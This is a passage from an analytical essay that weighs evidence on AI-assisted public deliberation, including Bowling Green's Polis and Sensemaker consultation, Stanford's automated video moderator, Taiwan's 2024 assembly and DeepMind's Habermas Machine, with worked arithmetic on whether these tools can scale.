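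The way Polis chooses which statements to show can also make a community look more harmonious to its own members. Under its usual formula, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the priority of a similar one with ten disagreements. Gelauff found that from March 2025 a bug gave every statement the same priority. Bowling Green's consultation ran until 17 March, so the rule may have changed while people were still voting. For at least the first few weeks, participants probably saw statements that were more popular, on average, than the full set their neighbours had written.

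The organisers surveyed participants afterwards but report no survey beforehand, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. It is also somewhat unclear what the survey found. Apolitical reports that 83 per cent of participants surveyed thought the exercise would lead to a better plan. The Ash Center's *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input* reports that 83 per cent gained a better understanding of different viewpoints and 70 per cent felt more confident that their voice mattered.

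If the Ash Center is right, that is modest evidence that reading other people's statements was useful. But the evidence relies on participants' own assessment, and people who enjoyed the consultation were probably more likely to answer the survey. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI systems should be judged on the quality of deliberation rather than on user satisfaction. By Fishkin's definition, the 7,890 participants did not deliberate, so the consultation can't be judged on that basis.

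### How the AI summaries worked

After the voting ended, Jigsaw's Sensemaker software used Google's language model, Gemini, to turn the statements and votes into a report. Jigsaw describes the process as follows.

1. Sensemaker repeatedly prompts Gemini to identify topics and subtopics, and to sort the statements into them. In Bowling Green this produced 12 topics and about 70 subtopics.
2. Gemini summarises each subtopic using only the statements in it.
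3. Sensemaker feeds these summaries back to Gemini, which writes an overview from them.
4. Within each subtopic, Sensemaker uses the vote counts to pick out statements with high agreement or disagreement.

Anyone with the data can check the last step against the votes, so it doesn't depend on a language model's account of what people think. The overview is riskier because it is a summary of the subtopic summaries, and an unusual view can be left out at either stage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions.

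Bowling Green's own report seems to contain an example. The AI-written summary of "Equity & Inclusion" mentions immigrants and refugees, cultural diversity, economic empowerment, accessibility and racial equity. It doesn't mention LGBTQ+ people, although Polygraph counts 21 ideas on LGBTQ+ support, as many as on racial equity and more than the 18 each on accessibility and economic empowerment. During the consultation, Innovation Engine's co-founder also listed a local Fairness Ordinance among the common topics. Anti-discrimination laws of this type usually cover sexual orientation and gender identity.

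Although the summary omits LGBTQ+ support, the report's chart shows it as a subtopic, and readers can search the individual ideas. An official who read only the summary would still have missed it. The report includes advice to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions.

Sensemaker clearly saved time. Jigsaw, the company that made the tool, reports that local leaders estimated it spared them an average of 28 days of sifting through responses, and that 90 per cent of those surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted. These figures are self-reported, but sorting 3,940 ideas by hand would plausibly take weeks.

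### What officials did with the results

The results went to more than 100 "listening partners", including Bowling Green's city manager and the president of Western Kentucky University, according to the WKU Herald, the university's student newspaper. The eight volunteer groups also reviewed the results and combined them with their own ideas. Innovation Engine and a steering committee then drew up nine priority initiatives, which they presented to the county government on 30 April 2026.

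Only about 100 local leaders and other volunteers therefore discussed the options at length, while online participants supplied ideas and votes. Adding these meetings to the online vote does not give the process political equality, deliberation and mass participation all at once, because ordinary residents did not have an equal chance of joining the groups.

It is also hard to tell how much the votes changed the plan. The first of its nine initiatives is coordinated branding for the region, and others cover childcare, career training and health. Warren County describes the initiatives without giving vote totals, so readers can't tell which came from the public and which from the volunteers. Traffic on Scottsville Road was one of residents' most immediate concerns, according to *Community Sentiment Analysis*, but the plan's initiative on land use and infrastructure does not mention it.

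The riverfront is the clearest case of influence. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that over 80 per cent of the feedback on redeveloping it was positive (*What Could BG Be?*), and the county then approached the federal government for funding. The consultation may have strengthened the county's case, although parks and whitewater facilities were already in development, according to the strategic plan.

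Planners are using the votes more systematically for the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. *Community Sentiment Analysis* sorts groups of ideas into those with broad support, those with shared opposition and those that divide the opinion groups. It includes some findings that local boosters may not have wanted, such as a generally negative response to branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital". It states that it should inform the planning committees' deliberation, not replace it.

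### The claim about dialogue among tens of thousands

Weinberg (2026) makes a much bigger claim for AI in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He writes that AI enables "structured, high-quality dialogue among tens of thousands rather than dozens of people". Bowling Green doesn't support this claim, because it had fewer than 8,000 participants and they could not reply to one another. Weinberg does not cite it, but his own examples are no better evidence of dialogue.

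His largest example is a consultation for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which he says AI tools processed input from over 100,000 respondents and helped inform the Bletchley Declaration. He doesn't explain how these people were recruited, what they were asked or whether they ever heard from one another, so the figure needs more support before anyone relies on it. He also cites Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses about land use, and Engaged California, a state programme first used to consult people about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

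As Weinberg describes them, these examples mostly involve using AI to read what people wrote to a government. That is useful, but he exaggerates when he says a city couldn't have done it before. One person could read 4,000 responses in about eight weeks, at five minutes each. Tens of thousands of people voted in Aufstehen's Polis conversation in 2018, so voting on that scale didn't depend on language models either. AI makes it much less work to summarise a large crowd's views, but dialogue also requires the people in the crowd to answer one another.

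Later in the paper, Weinberg more cautiously calls AI a "partial but meaningful solution" to the tradeoff between scale and depth. He also warns that public institutions lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to use these tools responsibly. Without technical staff of their own, they depend on private suppliers and often waive or make poor use of their right to inspect the software. No international standard exists for AI tools used in democratic deliberation.

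Bowling Green avoided some of these problems, because Polis and Sensemaker are open source and the public can search the ideas. But Weinberg also recommends that participants check and correct an AI summary before it reaches decision-makers. The organisers describe no such step. Someone who had submitted one of the 21 ideas on LGBTQ+ support might well have noticed that the summary left those ideas out.

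## Video discussion groups run by software at Stanford and in Taiwan

The people who voted in Bowling Green never spoke to one another. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform gets many people talking by dividing them into video groups of about ten that all follow the same agenda. In each group, an automated moderator manages speaking turns and the agenda and handles incivility. The platform is an AI-assisted hybrid, meaning that it uses AI to combine features of small deliberating groups with participation by large numbers of people.

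Fishkin's lab developed the platform with Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Meta held its Community Forums on the platform, and its metaverse forum of December 2022 is still the largest event held on it. The organisers assigned 7,863 people to its groups, almost exactly as many as voted in Bowling Green. Meta and Stanford have published lower figures for that forum because reports usually count only people who completed both surveys.

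### How the software runs a group

The software randomly assigns people to groups of 8 to 15 as they arrive. They watch instructions and introduce themselves, then discuss a few agenda items over about an hour. The organisers vet arguments for and against each proposal, and the software displays them beside the video.

Each participant's microphone stays muted until she presses a button to speak. If someone else is talking, she joins a queue that everyone can see, and she gets 45 seconds when her turn comes. She can also interrupt for 15 seconds, which people mostly do to report a sound problem or ask for clarification. Anyone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt to speak, and if the whole group is silent for 20 seconds, everyone gets one.

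Any member can call a private vote on whether to move to the next item. The motion passes if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, vote for it, so two people in a group of ten could end a discussion if only three responded. If the group never votes to move on, the software ends the item at 120 per cent of its allotted time, or when the allotted time runs out if it is the last item.

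The group spends the final 15 minutes writing questions for the experts. Each member submits one, and everyone ranks the full list. The software combines the rankings using a Borda score, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. The group then suggests improvements, starting with the top question, and ranks the list twice more to choose the two it will send.

| Task | How the platform does it | Role of AI |
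|---|---|---|
| Ordering speakers | First-come queue and a timer | None |
| Prompting quiet members | Timer and a stock of prepared messages | Finds the least-discussed argument, which some messages mention |
| Moving through the agenda | Clock and group votes | None |
| Spotting abuse | Word list, members' reports and a toxicity score | Transcribes speech and scores it |
| Choosing a group's questions | Members write and rank them | None |
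| Combining questions from all groups | Clusters similar questions and picks or writes one for each | Does most of the work |

The automated moderator therefore mostly keeps time, manages the speaking queue and collects votes. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a study by Fishkin's group, calls the platform "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-facilitated" because the members decide for themselves at crucial points. It also lists intervening in uncivil language among the platform's functions, but Gelauff and colleagues describe a more limited role. When the software flags a remark as potentially abusive, it polls the other members and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can silence or remove the speaker.

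No one in the group has the job of correcting false statements. Stanford also tells its human moderators not to correct them, so the software-run groups are no worse than an ordinary Deliberative Poll in this respect, but the quality of the information depends entirely on the briefing materials and the experts.

The queue gives everyone the same opportunity to speak, but not necessarily equal speaking time. After instructions and question-writing, an hour-long session leaves about 40 minutes for discussion, enough for 53 full turns. In a group of ten, each person could have about five turns, or four minutes. But someone who keeps pressing the button can take several turns in a row when nobody else is waiting. The developers also tried a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but dropped it because people preferred a queue they could understand.

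The prompts to speak are the main protection for quiet members, but a fault kept them off participants' screens from February 2025 to February 2026, although the logs recorded them as shown. The forums on AI agents and AI wearables took place in November 2025, so nobody in those groups saw a prompt.

A crowded agenda can limit people's speaking time more than any speaking queue. Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots scheduled 3.8 hours of small-group time for 38 proposals. That is six minutes per proposal, or 40 seconds for each member of a group of nine, before subtracting time for introductions and questions.

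### Comparisons with human moderators

The best test of the automated moderator took place in Finland in November 2023. Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes a "Citizens' Parliament" of 671 people, recruited from a random sample of 30,000. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, meet on Zoom with a human moderator, or use an online platform with automated moderation. Groups of around ten all discussed the same four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. All participants received briefing materials and could question experts.

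The researchers measured opinions, political knowledge, trust and hostility between political camps. Participants learned in all three conditions, and their opinions changed in the same direction, though by slightly different amounts. *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, published by Sitra, one of the organisers, reports that support for legalising cannabis increased and support for lifting the excise duty on diesel fell. It quotes Herne as saying that the automated version was considerably less expensive.

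Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence than a comparison of two separate events, but it still can't show that the three methods are equivalent. With roughly 220 people in each condition, support for a proposal could differ by about nine percentage points between two conditions by chance alone. Surveying the same people before and after makes the comparison more precise, but it becomes less precise because group members influence one another. The experiment would probably have detected a moderator that ruined the discussion, but it could have missed one that made it modestly worse.

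Gelauff and colleagues report that a similar audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly the same result. It took place in May 2025, during the fault, so its participants can't have seen any speaking prompts. This is some reason to think the prompts matter less than the structure around them, though a single trial isn't enough to be sure.

Evidence on equal participation is weaker. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, compared an online Deliberative Poll in Japan with an earlier in-person one on a very similar topic. They found that the platform performed on par with human moderators and did well on participation across income and education levels. They also present preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally online. But different people attended the two events, so the software may not be the cause. Siu and Wakao, in *Effectiveness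 of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform*, set out to compare what people said, using transcripts from a 2020 poll on solar power in Tokyo and a 2012 in-person poll on national energy policy. The polls were held eight years apart and on different subjects, so any difference between them is hard to interpret.

The platform's largest American test was a Deliberative Poll on climate and energy in September 2021. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that 962 people, selected from a probability-based panel, deliberated in 104 groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Most changes were towards doing more about climate change, but Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events had rated human moderators.

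These results show that groups without a human moderator can produce the kind of opinion change seen at Fishkin's in-person events. They don't isolate the moderator's effect, because the control group also had no briefing materials, experts or discussion.

Meeting online has a drawback that opinion surveys may not capture. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that they have been unable to replicate on screen the camaraderie people find over coffee and shared meals. McKinney and Chwalisz raised the same worry about large processes run by software. The Finnish result suggests that people can reach similar conclusions without socializing in person, at least over a few hours. A citizens' assembly that has to work together for months may depend more on camaraderie.

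### Taiwan's 2024 assembly on information integrity

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used the platform for a national deliberation on how AI could help deal with false information and deepfakes. The ministry ran it with National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which describes the event in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

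The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says it received thousands of valid responses and chose 447 people by stratified random sampling, which means drawing people at random within categories such as gender and education so that the group's makeup matches the population's.

Tang compares getting the text to being called for jury service, but jurors have to turn up, while people could ignore the text. Texting random numbers was still a good start, because recipients didn't have to belong to a survey panel. Even 6,000 replies would be a response rate of only 3 per cent. Stratifying the replies makes the assembly resemble Taiwan's population on the characteristics the ministry chose, but people who answer a government text about AI may still think differently from those who delete it.

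The make-up of the groups raises another question about political equality. According to Participedia, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners and 32 of general citizens. If the groups were about the same size, practitioners made up 27 per cent of the assembly, which is hard to reconcile with Tang's description of a sample that mirrored the population even by occupation. That description may fit only the general groups, which would have had about 325 members. In that case, any result that pools all 44 groups gives people in the industry extra weight. Keeping practitioners apart may have stopped them from dominating the other participants, but it also meant that practitioners and general citizens did not hear each other in the small groups.

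The assembly took one afternoon, split into two sessions. It scheduled two hours of group time for four topics, so each member of a group of ten had at most three minutes per topic. One topic was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that participants discussed how to balance this with government oversight and covered technical, regulatory and educational aspects. Of the 447 participants, 436 attended throughout and completed both surveys.

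In a later account, Tang says that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go forward. The platform doesn't normally have such a demanding rule. Under the usual procedure, a question can win on its total score even if several members rank it last, and participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree.

Taiwan has about 23 million people, so roughly one in 52,000 took part. The assembly was a mini-public with cheaper moderation, and like any other mini-public, it lacked mass participation.

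### The arithmetic of a million participants

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Online Deliberation Platform*, the software is designed to let an unlimited number of people deliberate in small groups at the same time. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* treats this as a possible answer to Lafont's objection about the people left outside a sample, because those people could deliberate too. The intended use is something like Deliberation Day.

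Events so far have been much smaller. Tang says the Taiwanese assembly ran about 45 groups at once. Gelauff and colleagues list an American event in October 2025 with 3,028 people in a single session of a little over an hour, though that session may have had several time slots. A million participants would be 127 times as many as in the metaverse forum. More servers could probably handle the video, but it is harder to say what else would have to grow.

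A million people divided into groups of ten make 100,000 groups. In an eight-hour event, participants would spend eight million hours, and a human moderator for each group would add another 800,000. The automated moderator therefore removes one eleventh of the total human time, and participants still have to supply the rest.

The software also saves less money than it appears to. At $30 an hour, 100,000 human moderators would cost $24 million, plus the expense of finding and training them. Paying the million participants the $150 stipend that Ackerman and Fishkin proposed would cost $150 million. But no organiser could realistically recruit that many moderators for one day, so software could make such an event possible even if it saves only a small part of the cost.

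Some human work would grow with the number of groups. If one group in 50 had a remark that needed a supervisor's decision, supervisors would have to make 2,000 decisions. Each group also sends two questions to the experts, for a total of 200,000, and an hour-long panel might answer twelve. Stanford's software can cluster similar questions and pick a representative set within minutes, which is a good use of AI. But most people would hear an answer to somebody else's question, and would learn about the other 99,999 discussions only through the twelve questions and their answers.

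Online groups would improve on Deliberation Day in one important way, because software can mix people from the whole country instead of only neighbours. If two parties are equally popular nationally, only about one in 500 random groups of ten will have supporters of just one party.

Rational ignorance would remain in larger events. A participant in Taiwan had one of 447 votes, and in an event with a million people she would have one of a million. Being one of ten people in her group would still give her some reason to prepare, if only to avoid embarrassment. But her group would be one of 100,000, and the chance that its discussion affected the national result would be tiny. Gelauff and colleagues concede that ensuring attendance would remain challenging, and that attendance may become more volatile when joining takes little commitment.

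The platform's record provides little evidence of how many people would accept an open invitation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three large events on the platform, notes that polling firms recruited the participants, who received reasonable compensation. Even people who joined the metaverse forum spent an average of only 2.4 of the five scheduled hours in groups, counting those who dropped out.

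A million people would be only about 0.4 per cent of American adults. Getting half of all American adults to deliberate for eight hours each would take 13 million groups and about a billion hours of participants' time.

### Whether AI makes it easier to take part

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) reply to this arithmetic in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They first argue that when AI summarises what people say, moderates their discussions or prompts them to reflect, the cost of one more participant is "computational rather than human". They add that the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold each year.

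That is true of the organisers' costs, but it doesn't account for the time participants give up. Their other argument, which addresses this more directly, is that AI can lower the barriers to taking part through live translation, simpler language, text read aloud, and help for people who struggle to put a view into words. They cite an experiment on the participation platform adhocracy+, in which recommending comments to users increased participation.

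Stanford's platform runs each group in a single language. Meta's 2024 forum had no Tamil groups, so it excluded Indians who spoke only Tamil. With good translation, they could have joined any group.

But this would probably do more for political equality than for mass participation. Suppose that ten in every hundred adults can't take part because of language or reading difficulties, and that 15 of the other 90 choose to. If AI removed the barrier and the ten were as willing as everyone else, turnout would rise from 15 to just under 17 per cent. It would be a considerable gain for a group that had been shut out to have its fair share of seats, but over 80 per cent of adults would still not take part, for the usual reasons.

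AI could also reduce the effort of becoming informed. Whether this changes anything depends on why people don't make that effort now. Downs's purely self-interested voter expects to gain only a tenth of a cent. If her time is worth $20 an hour, that justifies about a fifth of a second of reading, which is too short for any summary. For someone who also cares about her fellow citizens, a clear ten-minute explanation might make the effort worthwhile. So easier information should bring in people who were already nearly willing to take part. Enríquez and colleagues don't estimate how many such people there are.

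Enríquez and colleagues say that individual AI tools have worked in well-designed trials, but they don't claim that the tools are dependable in everyday use yet. They also warn that models trained mostly on English perform worse in other languages, so the tools would be less helpful to some of the people who need translation most.

### The people whom AI might put off

AI could also create a new barrier to participation. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 German adults, who matched the population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or detecting disruption. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by people. After each one, respondents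 rated their interest in joining such a session and how good they expected it to be.

Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. The difference is small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but precisely measured. Expected quality was lower by almost the same amount. Respondents were especially wary of AI for processing information and arguments, which includes summarising, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions. Many researchers consider these its most promising uses. Respondents were no more worried about AI checking facts than about people doing it, though Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think current AI is less reliable at this task.

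The penalty depended on what people already thought of AI. The estimated penalty was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried than average. People who saw large benefits in AI were, if anything, slightly keener on AI-run sessions.

These respondents stated their interest in a hypothetical event and didn't have to commit any time. The Finnish participants who used the automated moderator seem to have been as satisfied as the others, so the reluctance may fade with experience. But they had already agreed to take part. Participant surveys leave out people who would refuse because a machine runs the discussion, so high ratings can't show how many such people there are.

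If the penalty affects actual attendance, it would do the most damage when the subject is AI. Suppose half the population is worried about AI and half is not, and that 10 per cent of the worried and 12 per cent of the others accept an invitation. The worried would then be 45 per cent of participants instead of 50, so the group would be skewed on the question it was discussing. Weighting would be unlikely to correct this, because pollsters usually weight by education and other familiar social inequalities, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the new divide does not follow them.

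Organisers could ask people about their attitudes to AI in the recruitment survey and weight by the answers, which Meta and YouGov did not do in 2023. They could also describe the software accurately, since much of what Stanford calls an AI-assisted moderator is a queue with a 45-second timer. People who object to a machine interpreting their arguments may not object to a timed queue. Anyone still unwilling could join a group with a human moderator. The Finnish experiment suggests that such groups would reach similar conclusions, and the extra cost would be modest if only a few people wanted one.

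## The Habermas Machine: an AI mediator that drafts common ground

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, a language model system that turns people's written opinions into a statement meant to win the whole group's agreement. Its users never talk to one another, whereas Stanford's software runs a conversation but writes nothing about what the group thinks. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

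The system is relevant to the trilemma because a thousand people can write to a mediator at once, whereas a thousand five-minute speeches would take 83 hours. So far, though, the evidence comes from small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on groups of up to five people in the United Kingdom.

### How the system writes a group statement

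A group considers one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing her opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long and usually included a reason.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what she wrote.
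4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several statements to show the group.
5. The participants rank the statements they see, and the software counts these real votes in the same way.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
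7. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The second model learned to make its predictions from earlier participants' rankings. For each person, it gives every statement a score. If two statements score *a* and *b*, the model treats the chance that she prefers the first as

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.

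Suppose Ana wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Carla would lower it once schools teach more about politics. With three candidate statements instead of 16, the predicted rankings might look like this.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the age to 16 now | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Lower it once schools teach more politics | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Keep it at 18 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |

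Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a three-way tie. The system instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Carla prefer teaching politics in schools first to lowering the age now, and Ana and Carla prefer it to keeping the age at 18. The schools statement wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one.

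Majorities can also form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. Suppose that among nine people, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, more than the 5 for C's direct win over A, so A comes first. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model has written all of them.

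The weak point is the prediction of people's preferences. If the second model wrongly predicted that Carla would rank "lower the age to 16 now" first, that statement would beat each rival two votes to one in the simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. Participants vote afterwards, but only on the statements the simulated election selects. If none of these resembled the schools statement, Carla could only ask for it in her critique.

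### Results with small groups

The research involved 5,734 people, about 2,500 of whom provided training data for the models. Most came from an online crowdsourcing site, and the researchers recruited only 200 people to match the UK population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), an overview of AI in deliberation, wrongly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample of UK residents.

| Experiment | Participants | What it tested |
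|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | Whether groups prefer the AI's statements to a person's |
| Main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | Whether critiques improve statements and groups become less divided |
| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Whether revised statements improve because of the critiques |
| No mediator | 372 in 75 groups | Whether reading one another's opinions has the same effect |
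| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Whether the results hold for a sample resembling the UK |

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member of each six-person group to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The margin is fairly narrow, and the human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

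The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the human mediators', and length affected people's ratings. Participants still agreed more strongly with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. According to the paper's opening summary, outside judges also rated the AI higher for "perceived fairness", but the detailed results are less favourable. The panel saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, though it thought the human mediators were more likely to have written their own opinions into them.

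Participants in the main experiments preferred statements revised in response to their critiques over the originals 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might like a revision just because they have worked for it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but one version of the system never received them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

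The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They calculated an agreement score by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so an eight-point rise amounts to one net switch in every five discussions, or one participant in 25. Participants reported moving closer to the group's view in 30 per cent of discussions and not changing their minds in 60 per cent.

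Agreement did not rise among the 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, which is good evidence that the process did more than expose people to other views. But these participants skipped the critique stage, so they also put less thought into the question. In an exploratory analysis, views converged about as much in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. So the benefit may come from having any mediator, with AI mainly making mediation cheaper and faster, since it wrote in seconds a statement that took a person several minutes.

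### The weight given to the minority

A system that searches for agreement could reach it by ignoring whoever disagrees. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used another language model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They placed each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and calculated how far the minority's opinions had moved the group statement towards them.

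On average, 29 per cent of a group was in the minority. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statement, which was therefore proportional, and 0.36 in the statement revised after the critiques. In the revised statement, a member of the minority counted for about 1.4 times as much as a member of the majority. That departs slightly from counting everyone equally, but the group-aware score in Anthropic's exercise can depart from it far more when one opinion group is small.

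This measure is informative but rough. A text's place on the line accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed with the proposal. The measure also shows which way a statement leans but captures little of its reasoning, so a statement on the voting age could lean the right distance towards Ben without mentioning his main argument.

People's own views shifted somewhat towards the majority, even though the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted more when they saw more majority-leaning statements.

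### The test on a representative sample

In April and May 2023 the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions in small groups. Participants again preferred the revised statements, and their groups again became less divided.

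Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, and opinion on Brexit did not move.

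These shifts are smaller than the 40-point fall in Japan's pension poll, but participants here spent three hours on nine questions, compared with a weekend on one in Japan. Tessler and colleagues report no control group for the assembly, so the news, or writing about the questions, could explain part of the change. They checked whether slanted AI statements might be responsible and found no significant link, but the estimate pointed in that direction, and about 125 group discussions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

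With 200 members, the assembly included about one in 340,000 people in the UK.

### What the system offers on each of the three values

Much of the same team returned to the Habermas Machine in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), which they had presented at a Columbia University workshop in 2025. Tessler and colleagues ask how the system might help with each part of the trilemma. Most of their suggestions go well beyond the experiments.

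| Value | Tested with participants | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Political equality | Equal weight for each predicted ranking; the minority's pull on the statement | Letting people correct their predicted rankings; a more representative set of candidates |
| Mass participation | Groups of up to five | A thousand opinions in one input, or 100 tables of ten |
| Deliberation | Private opinions, critiques and votes | AI that informs people, helps them express a view, or supports fact-checking |

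They divide the problem of political equality according to the system's three jobs: writing candidate statements, predicting rankings and counting votes. Counting is the easiest to make fair because anyone can inspect the rule. An organiser who wanted to give minorities more weight could change the rule openly.

Counting predicted votes equally means little if the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, so their predicted votes could go to statements they dislike. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. That would work well for Carla, who would have only three statements to check, but people might not bother if there were dozens of long statements. Participants could also misstate their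 views to influence the result, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know how much difference this would make.

The candidates themselves are the hardest part. In the 2024 experiments, the only safeguard was that the model could not offer exactly the same statement twice. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, criticise the system for applying fairness only after the statements exist, which gives the language model a hidden power over the agenda. Their alternative builds fairness into the writing. For each participant, a language model prompted with her opinion scores every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). The software then searches for the statement *X* with the highest value of

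min *Uᵢ*(*X*),

where *Uᵢ*(*X*) is the total score from participant *i*'s model. In other words, it tries to do as well as possible for whoever likes the statement least.

The two approaches can choose differently. Suppose four of five people love statement A and the fifth hates it, while all five find statement B acceptable. The Schulze method picks A by four votes to one, and Blair and Larson's rule picks B. Blair and Larson report that their method does better than the Habermas Machine for the least satisfied participant, which is to be expected, since it is designed to help that person. The participants were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real people would prefer the statements. A rule that always chooses by the least satisfied person's rating also gives a single holdout considerable power.

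Tessler and colleagues conclude that the main technical limits on mass participation are disappearing. They point out that the amount of text the leading language models can take in at once grew roughly a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A thousand opinions of 65 words each come to 65,000 words, about the length of a short novel, and a current model can read that much at once.

That may well be true, but the other limits are people's time and effort. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants "must still read, write, and return as the discussion evolves". The 2024 participants gave about an hour and received more than the living wage, so their attendance is weak evidence of how many unpaid citizens would give the same time. Rational ignorance would also remain an obstacle.

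### A thousand people at a hundred tables

Tessler and colleagues favour splitting the crowd into small groups rather than feeding all the opinions into one model at once. A town's 1,000 residents would join 100 virtual tables of ten, so nobody would have to listen to all 999 others, and the mediator would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the tables in clusters of ten, treating their statements as opinions, and finally combine the ten clusters. If everyone took part in a 15-minute round at each level, one question would take 45 minutes.

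They have not tried this with participants. Even one table of ten would be twice the size of the largest group in their experiments.

The main danger is familiar from elections, where a party can win most of the seats without winning most of the votes. Suppose that each level simply adopted the view of a 6-to-4 majority. A view would need 6 of the 10 clusters, 6 tables in each of those clusters, and 6 people at each of those tables, or

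6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people.

So 216 residents could prevail over the other 784. With a fourth level and 10,000 people, 1,296 (13 per cent) would be enough.

This outcome requires those 216 people to sit in exactly the right places, which could happen if organisers seated people by neighbourhood or let friends sit together. Random seating makes it very unlikely. If 21.6 per cent of residents hold a view and everyone sits at random, the chance that they fill six or more seats at a table of ten is just under 1 per cent. They could expect to hold a majority at about one table in 100, far short of the 36 they need.

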